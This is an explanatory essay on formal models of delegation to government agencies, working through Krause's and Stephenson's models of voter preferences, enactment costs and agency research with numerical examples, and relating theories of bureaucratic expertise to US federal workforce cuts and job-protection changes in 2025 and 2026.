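Voters rarely get to choose whether an agency or a legislature makes policy, and politicians choose for them. In *Representative democracy and policy-making in the administrative state*, Krause (2013) models this choice with a voter and a politician who both have incomplete information and each have a view about whether the politician or the agency should make a policy. Krause derives the conditions under which the politician chooses what the voter prefers, can choose either without harming the voter, or goes against the voter's preference.

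The basic model of delegation can illustrate the difference. Put the voter's ideal point at 0 and the politician's at 2. If the politician decides, the outcome is 2 on average but misses by a shock with a variance of 4, so the voter loses 8 and the politician loses 4. The agency sees the whole shock and always achieves its own ideal point:

| Agency's ideal point | Voter's loss under the agency | Politician's loss under the agency | What the politician does |
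|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Delegates, as the voter would |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | Delegates, though the voter would not |
| −1 | 1 | 9 | Keeps the decision, though the voter would delegate |

When the agency's ideal point is 3, the voter is better off if the politician decides, even though the agency is better informed and always achieves the outcome it aims for.

Krause concludes, against Spence, that one cannot infer that policy-making by agencies will necessarily bring greater benefits than policy-making by elected institutions. This limited conclusion is compatible with Spence's 2002 claim that voters may prefer agencies under certain circumstances. But it does mean that one cannot assume voters gained whenever Congress handed a decision to an expert agency.

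### What informed voters would want

Nobody can directly observe what the median voter would want if fully informed. A poll can measure what people think about sulphur limits now, but not what they would think after a year of study. Farina (2000), in *Faith, Hope, and Rationality*, points out that Cross and Spence make no assumption about which goals people pursue. This makes their theory more realistic than one in which everyone is selfish, but also harder to refute. Officials who defy public opinion can always claim that voters would agree with them if they knew more.

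Researchers can partly get around voters' lack of information by informing a small group and asking what they think. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas brought random samples of their customers together for briefings and discussion, and the participants became much more willing to pay extra for renewable power. But the answers may depend on who writes the briefings, and nobody could organize such an event for every rule. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz concluded in 2015 that researchers knew almost nothing about whether rulemaking encourages informed deliberation more than legislation does.

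When a decision involves more than one issue, there may not be a median preference. In the acid-rain example, no package beats all the others, even if every group is fully informed. Spence can call the traded law unrepresentative only by taking each issue separately. That ignores how much each group cares about each issue, which defenders of vote trading think should count.

### Facts that experts can settle and values they cannot

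Better information can lead voters to disagree about a policy. Suppose one voter thinks society should spend up to $2 million to prevent a case of cancer, and another thinks it should spend up to $20 million. Both support a rule that they believe will cost $1 million per case. If the EPA then finds that the true cost is $10 million, the first voter will oppose the rule and the second will still support it, even though both accept the finding. If the true cost is $50 million, both will oppose it. The agency's research leads them to agree about the rule only when the cost falls outside the range between their limits.

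The LPE Project's *What Makes an Administrative Agency Democratic* argues more broadly that even when a legislature has fixed the goal, officials have to make value judgements about the means, because people disagree about what makes a means good. According to *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law*, this raises a problem of legitimacy, because the power of unelected officials becomes harder to justify as they make more of the substantive choices themselves.

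Cross and Spence argue that politicians are more likely than officials to act on values that differ from the voters', because elections give politicians reasons to do so. But removing those reasons does not give officials the same values as voters. People who choose to work at the EPA probably care more about pollution than the median voter does. If so, the sense of mission that makes the agency predictable also moves its policies away from what the median voter wants.

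In *A Civic Republican Justification for the Bureaucratic State* (1992), Seidenfeld accepts that many agency decisions are political choices and defends agencies because they deliberate over the objections they receive. However, the people they hear from are a poor sample of the public. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz report that most of the useful comments on proposed rules come from a few highly interested groups. On one Treasury rule about financial privacy, individuals sent most of the comments, but few of them distinguished the rule from the statute behind it. Officials could learn little from such comments about how the wider public would trade privacy against cost.

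Congress can make some value choices itself, as it did when it barred the EPA from considering cost when judging chemical risks. But it did not say how much risk is unreasonable, so EPA officials still have to decide that.

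## Stephenson's model of decision costs and agency expertise

The case for letting agencies decide is that they know more than legislators or voters, but agencies have to acquire that knowledge. The EPA had to spend staff time and money to learn what an asbestos ban would cost and how many cancers it would prevent, and it could have spent more or less. In the 2007 article that uses this example, Stephenson asks how much an agency will choose to learn, and how that choice changes when someone makes new rules harder to adopt.

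Critics of slow rulemaking argue that extra hurdles divert effort from research, while defenders argue that hurdles force agencies to research their rules thoroughly. In Stephenson's model, a hurdle can raise or lower an agency's expertise even if neither argument is correct. The effect depends on whether the agency would adopt the rule if it learned nothing more.

### The players and their payoffs

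The model has an agency and an overseer, which could be a court, a legislature or a budget office. The agency must decide whether to adopt a new rule, such as a ban on asbestos. The rule has a net benefit, b, which could be negative. Neither side knows b at the start, but both know its probability distribution, which has mean μ.

The overseer moves first and sets an enactment cost, k, which the agency must bear if it adopts the rule. Knowing k, the agency chooses p, its probability of learning b, and pays a research cost of c(p). It then either learns b exactly or learns nothing, and decides what to do. Each increase in p costs more than the last, and certainty is infinitely expensive. The payoffs are:

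agency's payoff = x(b − k) − c(p)

overseer's payoff = x(b − s) − αc(p)

Here x is 1 if the agency adopts the rule and 0 if not, and s measures how much more sceptical of the rule the overseer is than the agency. If s is 0.2, the overseer wants the rule only when b is above 0.2, while an agency that faces no enactment cost wants it whenever b is above 0. A negative s means the overseer is keener on the rule than the agency.

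Stephenson assumes that the overseer bears a share α of the research cost, where α is less than 1. One reason is that part of the cost to officials is lost slack, which the overseer does not miss. Another is that agencies tend to care more than outsiders do about the other projects that research displaces.

The enactment cost appears only in the agency's payoff. Stephenson treats it as a way to make the agency's work harder or easier, so it can represent paperwork and delay but not a budget cut. It can also be negative, which makes it a subsidy. For example, a statute might presume that the agency will act and require paperwork from officials who decide not to. An infinite cost or subsidy is equivalent to the overseer making the decision itself.

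### Why the same hurdle can raise or lower expertise

An agency gains from research only if the result might change its decision. Without research, it adopts the rule if μ is greater than k; with research, it does so if b is greater than k. Research therefore helps an agency inclined to adopt the rule only if b turns out to be below k, by preventing a mistake. It helps an agency inclined to do nothing only if b turns out to be above k, by revealing a worthwhile rule that the agency would otherwise have missed.

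Suppose the overseer now raises k slightly. An agency that would adopt the rule without research is certain to pay the extra cost unless it learns b, in which case it can avoid the cost whenever b is below k. Knowledge becomes more valuable to this agency, so it does more research. An agency that would do nothing without research pays the extra cost only if it does the research and finds that the rule is good. Knowledge becomes less valuable to it, so it does less research.

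Under the model's Proposition 1, raising the enactment cost k increases expertise if the uninformed agency would regulate and reduces it if the uninformed agency would not. Expertise peaks when k equals μ, because the uninformed agency is then indifferent between regulating and not regulating and has the most to gain from finding out which is right.

Stephenson applies the same reasoning to search warrants. Officers who would search a house on a hunch will investigate more beforehand if a warrant takes effort to get, even if the magistrate can't judge their evidence. Officers who would search only if they found more evidence will investigate less, because the effort of getting a warrant makes any evidence they find less useful. A legislature that wants searches to be better founded therefore has to know whether the police would search without investigating further.

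### A worked example

Suppose b is equally likely to take any value from μ − 1 to μ + 1, and research costs p²/4. This cost function is simpler than Stephenson's, which rises to infinity as p approaches 1, but the difference does not matter here because the agency never chooses a p above 0.5.

When μ = 0.4, b lies between −0.6 and 1.4, and an uninformed agency adopts the rule if k is below 0.4. In that case, learning b helps only if b is between −0.6 and k. That range has a width of 0.6 + k out of a total of 2, so b falls within it with probability (0.6 + k)/2. When it does, the agency avoids an average loss of half the width, which is also (0.6 + k)/2. The value of knowing b is the product of the two, (0.6 + k)²/4.

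The agency raises p until the marginal cost of research, p/2, equals this value, which gives p = (0.6 + k)²/2. Similar steps for an agency that would not regulate lead to a formula that covers both cases, provided k is within 1 of μ:

p = (1 − |μ − k|)²/2

The vertical bars mean the distance between μ and k, whichever is larger.

| Expected benefit (μ) | Enactment cost (k) | Agency's choice without research | Chance of learning b (p) |
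|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | Adopts the rule | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Adopts the rule | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Indifferent | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Does nothing | 0.32 |
| −0.4 | 0 | Does nothing | 0.18 |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | Does nothing | 0.08 |

With no enactment cost, the agencies with μ at 0.4 and −0.4 each learn b 18 per cent of the time. An enactment cost of 0.2 raises this to 32 per cent for the first agency, which expects the rule to be worthwhile, and lowers it to 8 per cent for the second, which does not.

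### The best cost for an overseer that agrees with the agency

Suppose the overseer has the same preferences as the agency (s = 0) and bears none of the research cost (α = 0). The ally principle suggests that the overseer should leave the agency alone. If μ is 0.4 and there is no enactment cost, an agency that did no research would always adopt the rule, giving the overseer an average payoff of 0.4. Knowing b lets the agency drop the rule when b is negative, which raises the average payoff by 0.6²/4, or 0.09. The agency learns b 18 per cent of the time, so the overseer's expected payoff is 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.09, or 0.416.

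An enactment cost of 0.3 raises p to 0.9²/2, or 0.405. But it also leads an informed agency to drop the rule when b is between 0 and 0.3, although both sides would be better off with the rule. This lowers the value of the agency's knowledge to the overseer from 0.09 to 0.0675. Because the agency is now informed more than twice as often, the overseer still expects 0.4 + 0.405 × 0.0675, or 0.427.

For any cost k from 0 to 0.4, the overseer's expected payoff is 0.4 + (0.6 + k)³(0.6 − k)/8. The payoff is highest when 3(0.6 − k) = 0.6 + k, so the best cost is 0.3. At a cost of 0.4 the agency learns the most, but the overseer gets only 0.425 because the agency drops too many good rules.

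The overseer interferes because it disagrees with the agency about research, even though they agree about the rule. The agency weighs the benefit of research against its full cost, while the overseer gets the benefit without bearing any of the cost. If the overseer bore half the research cost, the best enactment cost would be only 0.12. If it bore the full research cost, it would impose no enactment cost.

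Setting the cost too high can be much worse than setting none. If k is just above 0.4, the uninformed agency stops adopting the rule, and the overseer loses an average benefit of 0.4 in the half of cases where research fails. Its expected payoff drops from 0.425 to about 0.225. In this example, an indifferent agency's choice matters a great deal to the overseer, although Stephenson writes that it has no effect on either side's expected payoff. An overseer that wants the rule and is unsure of μ should therefore err toward a lower cost.

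### When the overseer and the agency disagree

If the agency's knowledge were fixed, the overseer would set k equal to s, so that the agency would adopt the rule exactly when the overseer, with the same information, would want it to. If the overseer cared only about how much the agency learns, it would set k equal to μ. The best cost k lies between s and μ (Proposition 2). It may equal μ, but it equals s only if s and μ are the same.

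Stephenson sets out eight combinations of views. In four of them, the agency would adopt the rule based on what it already knows. The table illustrates these with the uniform example, again setting μ at 0.4 and assuming that the overseer bears none of the research cost. Two rows show an overseer keener on the rule than the agency is, because the result then depends on how much keener.

| Overseer's view of the rule | s | Best k | p if k = s | p at the best k |
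|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the agency's | 0 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.405 |
| In favour, but a little less keen | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 0.475 |
| Against it on present knowledge | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.405 |
| A little keener than the agency | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| Much keener than the agency | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.045 | 0.101 |

An overseer that favors the rule slightly more than the agency does still wants to make adopting it costly. A subsidy of 0.1 would align the agency's aims with the overseer's, but the agency would then be so sure of adopting the rule that it would check the facts only one time in eight. With a cost of 0.15 instead, the agency is more than twice as likely to learn b, which is worth the loss of a few rules that the overseer would have liked. An overseer that favors the rule much more than the agency does finds this loss too large and pays a subsidy, though a smaller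 one than it would pay if the agency's expertise were fixed.

The overseer that opposes the rule also compromises. A cost of 0.8 would align the agency's aims with the overseer's, but it would also discourage the agency from looking for evidence that the rule is worth having after all.

In the other four combinations, the uninformed agency would do nothing, and the effects of enactment costs and subsidies are reversed. In an example from Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011), the benefit of a pollution rule is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The agency puts the rule's cost at 60, and the legislature puts it at 70. An enactment cost of 10 would align the agency's aims with the legislature's, but a subsidy of 10 would make the agency learn the most.

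If research costs the agency 12.5p² and the legislature nothing, the legislature does best with a subsidy of 5, which makes the rule easier to adopt, even though the legislature is more sceptical of the rule than the agency is. The agency learns the true benefit about 40 per cent of the time with the subsidy, compared with only 18 per cent with the enactment cost of 10.

### More than one way to regulate

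Agencies often have more options than a single rule. If the overseer has to impose the same enactment cost on every change, the results stay the same, with b standing for the benefit of whichever option turns out best. But an overseer may be able to charge more for some options than for others. In the next example, asbestos is equally likely to be very dangerous or only mildly dangerous, and the agency's payoffs are as follows:

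| | Ban | Warning labels | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Mildly dangerous | −6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 2 |

An uninformed agency requires labels and gets an average payoff of 4. An informed agency bans asbestos if it is very dangerous and does nothing otherwise, which raises the average payoff to 7, so the information is worth 3.

If the overseer imposes a cost of 2 on labels, the uninformed agency can get only 2, and the information is worth 5. If it imposes the cost on the ban instead, the uninformed agency still gets 4, but the informed agency averages only 6, so the information is worth 2. If it imposes a cost of 2 on both, the information is worth 4.

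Stephenson proves in general (Proposition 3) that raising the cost of the option an uninformed agency would choose increases expertise, and that raising the cost of any other option reduces it. Expertise is greatest when all the options look equally good to an uninformed agency, as they do in the example when labels cost 2. A legislature that wants a better-informed decision about asbestos should therefore make the compromise harder to adopt.

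The economist Dezső Szalay showed in 2005 that banning the compromise can have a similar effect. In the example, a ban on labels also makes the information worth 5, and it does no harm because labels are never the best choice for an informed agency. The case for a ban is weaker if the compromise might be right. In the model of *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), banning the option most likely to be best makes the agent learn more, but the losses when that option is best outweigh the gain.

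*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) adds that Szalay's result depends on tailoring the ban to the agent's research costs and initial beliefs. Otherwise, removing any option, even a middle one, may leave the principal worse off. An overseer that sets enactment costs has much the same problem, since it needs to know which option an uninformed agency would choose.

### Steering an agency towards one kind of research

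Stephenson's 2007 model has only one kind of research, but an agency can often choose what to study. Stephenson later gave an example in which a legislature gains by forbidding an agency to consider costs. A pollution rule has a 25 per cent chance of producing a benefit of 100, a 50 per cent chance of 50 and a 25 per cent chance of 0. The rule's cost is equally likely to be 40 or 60, so its expected net benefit is zero. The agency can spend 12 to learn the benefit or 4 to learn the cost.

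If the agency studies only the rule's cost, it adopts the rule when that cost is 40, for an average gain of 5, or 1 after subtracting research costs. If it studies only the benefit, it adopts the rule when the benefit is 100, for an average gain of 12.5, but only 0.5 after subtracting research costs. Studying both would bring an average gain of 15, but the research would cost 16. The agency therefore studies only the cost, while a legislature with the same view of the rule would much rather have it study the benefit.

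If the law bars the agency from considering cost, the agency will study the benefit instead. It will sometimes have to ignore a fact that both sides think relevant, but the legislature's expected gain rises from 5 to 12.5. The similar bar in the asbestos statute could have this effect, though Congress may have adopted it for other reasons.

### Who pays for the hurdle

In the worked example, the overseer gains from an enactment cost of 0.3 partly because it bears none of that cost. The agency adopts the rule about 82 per cent of the time, so it bears an average of 0.245 in enactment costs, while the overseer's expected payoff rises by only 0.011. If the overseer had to bear more than about 6 per cent of the enactment cost, it would do best to impose none.

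Stephenson states that the enactment cost that is best for the overseer may not be best for society. The example suggests that the gap could be very large. If enactment costs consist of hours of work and months of delay, the extra research they prompt may not be worth it. A procedure that also serves another purpose, such as collecting useful comments, is easier to justify. The model is therefore more useful for predicting what an overseer will do than for showing that more procedure would benefit the public.

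Stephenson notes in the 2011 article that an agency may research a question too much, for example if it has an excessive stake in one project or if delay preserves a bad policy. An overseer should then set costs that reduce research, by moving k away from μ.

### If the overseer cannot keep its word

The model assumes that the overseer can commit to an enactment cost before the agency does its research. In the worked example, the overseer will want to waive the cost of 0.3 once the research is finished, because by then it does only harm, stopping the agency from adopting rules with a benefit between 0 and 0.3. But if the agency expects a waiver, it will act as though the cost were zero, and its chance of learning b will fall back to 18 per cent. Hurdles written into a statute should be more believable than those an official can waive.

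Stephenson also assumes that the overseer will not overturn the agency's decision. The 2011 article shows what can happen without that assumption. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the agency wants a rule whose strictness matches the size of the risk. Its payoff is 100 minus the gap between the rule's strictness and the risk. An uninformed agency chooses 50 and gets 75 on average, while an informed one gets 100, so the information is worth 25.

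Now suppose a legislature that wants every rule to be 10 points laxer than the agency does can read the agency's research and change the rule. An uninformed agency ends up with a rule of 40 and gets 74 on average. An informed one ends up with a rule 10 points below what it wants and gets 90. The information is now worth only 16 to the agency, because the legislature uses it to move the rule toward its own preference. This adds to Dessein's case against easy overrides, which assumed that the agent's knowledge was fixed.

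The threat of being overruled can instead give an agency more reason to do research if evidence would lead it and the legislature to agree. Both might want to ban a chemical if it causes cancer and leave it alone if it does not, but disagree about what to do if nobody knows. If the agency would ban it in that case and the legislature would not, the agency can get a ban only by proving that the chemical causes cancer.

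### When the overseer sees only part of the work

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, drop the assumption that the overseer can commit, and they let it see some of the agency's effort. The agency can improve a rule through visible work, such as compiling a long record, and through hidden work, such as informal consultation. The overseer infers the rule's quality from the visible work and blocks the rule if it seems worse than the status quo. The overseer would like to threaten to block more rules, but because it cannot commit, the agency would not believe the threat.

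Suppose the quality of a rule is twice the square root of visible effort plus twice the square root of hidden effort, and the agency's cost is the square of its total effort divided by 4. Left alone, the agency puts in 1 unit of each kind of effort, for a quality of 4 and a payoff of 3. If the overseer accepts only rules with a quality of at least 4.33, the agency raises its visible effort to about 1.86. It also cuts its hidden effort to 0.64, because the extra visible effort makes each further unit of work more burdensome. Quality rises to 4.33, but the same total effort, divided evenly, would have produced 4.47.

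The agency's payoff falls to about 2.77. If it values the status quo at 2.9, it will drop the rule, though it would have adopted it without an overseer. It would also have adopted the rule if the overseer could see everything, because it could then reach the required quality by splitting its effort evenly, for a payoff of 2.96.

In this model, therefore, the agency has no reason to hide its work, and forcing it to disclose more won't help. The useful reforms make disclosure easier or the overseer more expert. In the 2007 model of enactment costs, by contrast, the overseer gains from a hurdle that gives it no information about the quality of the agency's work.

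If the agency's problem is slack, an overseer more hostile to regulation than society is can benefit society by demanding more effort, as long as it does not demand so much that the agency gives up. If the problem is bureaucratic drift, the overseer helps only when it deters a rule altogether, and society could do at least as well by banning such rules or abolishing the oversight.

### Partial answers and rewards for knowledge

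In the 2007 model, research reveals either everything or nothing, whereas real studies usually narrow the range of likely benefits. Suppose μ is 0.4 and a cheap survey would move the agency's estimate of the benefit to 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability. If enactment costs zero or 0.1, the agency would adopt the rule whatever the survey found, so the survey is worthless. If enactment costs 0.3, the agency would drop the rule after a low estimate and avoid an expected loss of 0.1. A low estimate has a probability of one half, so the survey is worth 0.05.

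Any effect is in the direction Proposition 1 predicts, but a small hurdle may have none. Stephenson also notes that research may help an agency design a better rule, not just decide whether to adopt it, so some research may be worthwhile even when the decision is not in doubt.

The model also assumes that an agency faces the same enactment cost whether or not it is informed. With μ at 0.4 and a cost of 0.4 in both cases, the agency learns b half the time. If the overseer can recognize an informed agency and lower its cost to 0.2, the agency learns b 72 per cent of the time. If knowledge instead makes a rule harder to adopt, perhaps because a detailed study gives opponents more to attack, the incentive to learn b can nearly vanish. An agency that faces a cost of 0.4 when informed and 0.2 when ignorant learns b only 10 per cent of the time.

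Stephenson expected effects in these directions but left them for later work. In *Working smart and hard?*, Turner (2017) modelled a court that may defer to an agency depending on how much effort the agency has made, and found that review can strengthen or weaken the agency's incentive to make that effort. A reward for expertise is therefore a useful addition to Stephenson's model, but review meant to provide one may not do so.

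The model also requires both sides to prefer a higher b. This assumption is reasonable if b measures lives saved per dollar, but it fails if one side's benefit is the other's harm. For example, a rule might move pollution from a region the agency cares about to one the overseer cares about. In that case, the more the agency knew, the better it could choose rules that the overseer dislikes. The overseer would therefore prefer the agency to be ignorant, and Proposition 2 would no longer hold.

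### Using bias to make agencies search

A president who wants a better-informed agency could also change who runs it. *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren 2014) models an agency that has to search for problems worth regulating, such as a harmful pollutant nobody has noticed, and then decides how strict to be. In the model, presidents gain from appointing officials whose views are more extreme than their own, because those officials do more research.

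A simple case of the equations in Bubb and Warren's 2012 draft shows the trade-off. In it, the agency's chance of finding a problem rises in proportion to what its head expects to gain from a rule. A head who shares the president's views gives the president a payoff of 0.5. A head who values the benefits of regulation 50 per cent more than the president does makes rules that are too strict for the president, but is 2.25 times as likely to find a problem, so the president's payoff rises to 0.84. If a reviewer with the president's views then corrects the strictness, the head searches a little less, but the president's payoff rises to 1.0.

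Zeal affects an agency's research differently in Bubb and Warren's model than in Stephenson's because the models differ in what happens if the agency learns nothing. Bubb and Warren's agency cannot regulate a problem it has not found, so greater zeal makes it search harder. Stephenson's agency may already have a proposal in hand, and greater zeal makes it more willing to adopt that proposal with little or no investigation. A zealous agency head may therefore be good at finding new dangers but bad at judging whether a favourite ban is justified.

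Bubb and Warren acknowledge that their result has a limit, because if the agency's views are too far from the reviewer's, the agency may hide what it finds, and rules will fit the circumstances less well. They illustrate their theory with examples from the Nixon administration but do not test it statistically.

### What would count as evidence

Stephenson's propositions follow from the model's assumptions, but it is hard to check whether real agencies behave as the model predicts. A researcher would have to measure how much an agency investigated, including work that never led to a rule, and know what the agency would have done without investigating. Counting finished rules is not enough, because a higher enactment cost can reduce their number whether the agency learns more or less.

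The history of asbestos regulation shows why the model is hard to test. If the EPA was already inclined to ban a substance, a moderate increase in the enactment cost after the 1991 court decision should have made it investigate more. A large increase could have raised the cost so far above the expected benefit that further investigation seemed pointless. The long gap before the 2024 ban fits the second possibility, but it would also fit an agency that knew a lot about asbestos and saw no way to act on that knowledge.

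A better test would use a change that made all of an agency's rules harder to adopt at once. If Stephenson is right, the agency should then do more research on proposals it was already set to adopt and less on those it doubted. If extra procedure simply drains the agency's resources, the agency should do less research on both.

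## Where an agency's knowledge comes from: its staff and the firms it regulates

Stephenson's model of decision costs and agency expertise treats an agency as a single actor that puts effort into acquiring knowledge when it expects to use it. In practice, the knowledge belongs to staff such as toxicologists and engineers, who can resign, and to regulated companies, which can withhold it. Both have their own aims, so the agency has much the same problem relying on them as a legislature has relying on the agency.

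### Why real authority encourages learning

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The head of an EPA office may have the right to choose how to control a pollutant. But if only the office's chemist has studied the options, the head will usually sign whatever the chemist proposes, so the chemist has the real authority.

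How hard the chemist studies depends on how likely the head is to step in. Suppose the chemist and the head each value their own favourite option at 1. The chemist's favourite is worth 0.8 to the head on average, and the head's favourite is worth 0.5 to the chemist. Some options are so bad that nobody will choose blindly, so whoever knows nothing accepts the other's proposal. The chemist learns about the options with probability e, and the effort this takes lowers the chemist's payoff by e²/2. The chemist therefore raises e until it equals the gain from being informed.

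If the head never learns anything, the chemist gains 1 from being informed and makes sure to find out. The head then gets 0.8. If the head independently learns about the options half the time, the chemist's knowledge matters only in the other half, so e falls to 0.5. The head now gets 1 half the time, 0.8 a quarter of the time, and nothing in the remaining quarter, when neither of them knows anything. That averages 0.7, so the head is worse off for knowing more, even before counting the time spent learning.

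The head can recover some of the loss by giving the chemist the right to decide. The chemist then learns the options 75 per cent of the time, because the head can no longer overrule a well-informed proposal, and the head's payoff rises to 0.725. But if the head already knows the options 90 per cent of the time, delegating reduces the head's payoff from about 0.91 to 0.85. Aghion and Tirole therefore expect superiors to keep the decisions they know most about.

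Overloading an agency's head has a similar effect to delegation. A head with too many decisions to study will approve some bad proposals, but the staff know this and put more work into their proposals.

In the model, subordinates also have a reason to hide information. A chemist who helps the head learn is more likely to be overruled, so they help only if the head's preferred option is worth more to them than the chance of getting their own way. When the head and a subordinate have very different aims, the subordinate may be more open if they are independent than if they have to obey.

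### Slackers and zealots

Real authority is of little use to officials who expect to lose their jobs. Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* combines job security and discretion in a model of why officials become experts. The model concerns knowledge that is worth more inside the government than outside it, such as how an agency's records work or why an earlier rule failed in court. Officials who spend years acquiring this knowledge can't easily sell it to another employer.

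The model has two kinds of official. "Zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about pay and effort. The legislature can't tell them apart. It first decides how much discretion to give a new official. The official then decides whether to do the work of becoming an expert, makes policy, and chooses whether to stay. One who wants to stay keeps the job with probability p, which measures job security. The legislature sees whether the official has become an expert and sets the discretion for the second period. Private employers pay more than the government.

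Slackers never become experts, because they plan to leave for better pay and the knowledge will be worthless to them elsewhere. A zealot may find expertise worthwhile. Suppose a zealot gives up 5 to become an expert and gets policy benefits worth 3 in the first period. In the second, staying on with wide discretion is worth 4 more than leaving policy to a successor, but the zealot gives up 1 in salary, for a net gain of 3. If p is the chance of keeping the job, expertise is worth 3 + 3p, and the zealot acquires it only if p is above two-thirds. At 90 per cent job security it is worth 5.7, and at 50 per cent only 4.5.

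Job security leads the zealot to acquire expertise only if it comes with discretion. If the legislature keeps such tight control that staying is worth only 1 more than leaving, the lower salary cancels that gain. Expertise is then worth 3 however safe the job is, so the zealot doesn't acquire it.

The legislature can therefore have one of two kinds of civil service. In one, officials have no discretion, learn nothing and leave early. In the other, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence", the experts who stay are all zealots, who use their discretion to move policy towards what they want. The legislature cannot have the neutral experts of the Progressives' ideal, because neutral officials have no reason to become experts.

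The basic model of bureaucratic drift takes the difference in aims between the legislature and its officials as given. In this account, the legislature creates that difference by rewarding expertise with discretion, and it may be right to do so. But it does better with clerks without expertise if the officials' aims are too far from its own, or if there is little uncertainty for expertise to reduce.

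A service can also have too many zealots. A zealot who expects an equally committed successor can leave for a better salary and still see expert policy made. Gailmard and Patty show that if nearly all recruits are zealots, none of them will acquire expertise.

Gailmard and Patty probably go too far in ruling out neutral experts. Many scientists take pride in accurate work whatever policy it supports. Some skills, such as statistics, are also valuable to private employers, though Gailmard and Patty limit their claim to knowledge that loses value outside government. They also leave out much of the usual case against job security, that it protects people who do their jobs badly. In their model slackers leave by choice, so the legislature never has to dismiss one.

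### What happens when experts leave

In 2019 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the US government's land, announced that it would move its headquarters from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado. Many employees retired or found other jobs instead of moving. *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* (Bednar, 2023) reports that the headquarters lost 34 per cent of its employees with more than 25 years' experience. Staff told reporters that the loss delayed policy and made it harder to assess proposed rules and laws.

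This supports the idea that some expertise belongs to particular people and leaves with them. But the evidence of the effects comes from employees, who mostly had reason to dislike the move, and nobody can say how good the bureau's decisions would have been without the move. The Agriculture Department has since planned a larger relocation. In October 2026 a judge blocked it from moving about 2,600 employees while a legal challenge proceeds, as Heckman (2026) reports in *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*.

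Bednar also tested the link between autonomy and expertise across the government, using more than 190 million personnel records. Bednar scored each of 261 agencies on the education, experience and pay of the employees involved in making policy, and on their number and share of the agency's workforce. Agencies with more structural independence from the president had higher scores.

The finding agrees with Gailmard and Patty, but it supports them less strongly than the number of records suggests. Congress may give independence to agencies whose work already requires experts. Several independent financial regulators can also pay more than ordinary agencies, which raises their scores directly. And an agency's independence is different from its staff's job security, which most career officials had in both kinds of agency.

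### Staff cuts and weaker job protection in 2025 and 2026

The US government's large workforce cuts since then should eventually provide better evidence. According to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), 22 major agencies lost nearly 378,000 employees during 2025 and hired about 127,000. Their combined workforce fell by more than 11 per cent between December 2024 and January 2026. The Department of Homeland Security lost about 1 per cent of its staff and the Department of Education more than 45 per cent.

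The federal workforce had a net loss of 258,108 employees between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, according to *Workforce Changes*, published by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources department. Some of the defence data are incomplete. The GAO measured a fall of nearly 256,000 up to January 2026. The two counts cover somewhat different agencies, but together they suggest that most of the shrinkage took place in 2025.

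Most of the people who left were not dismissed. OPM counts 141,084 who accepted deferred resignation, a scheme that paid them for months after they stopped work. *Federal workforce's toll after a year of DOGE and Trump* (Bloomberg News, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OPM's director put that year's involuntary departures at about 24,000 out of 317,000. An agency may lose more expertise through an offer open to nearly everyone than through the same number of selected dismissals, because people with good outside job offers or a pension waiting have the most reason to accept. The totals can't show whether this happened, since an agency that lost 10 per cent of its staff might have lost half the people who understood one programme, or none.

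The administration also weakened job protection for some of those who stayed. A June 2026 order moved about 8,000 senior posts that influence policy into a category called Schedule Policy/Career. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that these remain career jobs with non-partisan hiring, but that their holders are now "at-will" employees. McKenzie's *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (2026) explains that they can no longer appeal against a suspension, demotion or dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers remain forbidden, but OPM (2026) has left the employing agencies to enforce those bans instead of the Office of Special Counsel, an outside body.

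The order covers far fewer people than the 50,000 estimated in February (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026). E&E News' *Trump rattles federal workforce with latest order* reports that it covers well under 1 per cent of the workforce, but that 97 per cent of the posts are in the top grades. Gailmard and Patty would expect to find expert zealots in jobs like these.

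The administration's stated reason also fits the model. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026) quotes the rule's description of "policy resistance" by career staff as a significant problem. A service of politicized experts would produce such resistance, and making dismissal easier is one way to reduce it. Gailmard and Patty predict that easier dismissal will also reduce expertise. The loss should come slowly, because today's senior officials have already acquired their knowledge. The officials most likely to change their behaviour are younger ones deciding whether a specialism is worth ten years' work.

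Courts have not settled how far presidents may go in dismissing career employees. The Trump administration has fired some under Article II of the Constitution instead of civil service law. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman held that such firings break that law and violate the separation of powers (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). In December a court let an immigration judge contest an Article II dismissal (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). The president's power to remove the heads of agencies is a separate dispute.

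Easier dismissal can also stop an agency from using the knowledge it has. Lindsey Gailmard's *Reputation and Accountability* (2024) models a political appointee whose expertise the president can't observe directly. If the appointee relies on career staff, the president may conclude that the appointee doesn't know enough. A less expert appointee who fears removal therefore decides without the staff, who know more, and the president gets a worse policy. In this model the president can gain by choosing an appointee whose aims differ somewhat from the president's own, which is another exception to the ally principle.

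### Why agencies learn from the firms they regulate

Even a well-staffed agency has to ask companies for much of what it needs to know. A chemical maker knows what its process emits and what a filter would cost. A drug company runs the trials on its own drug. The agency could repeat some of this work, but that would be expensive and would often require the company's cooperation.

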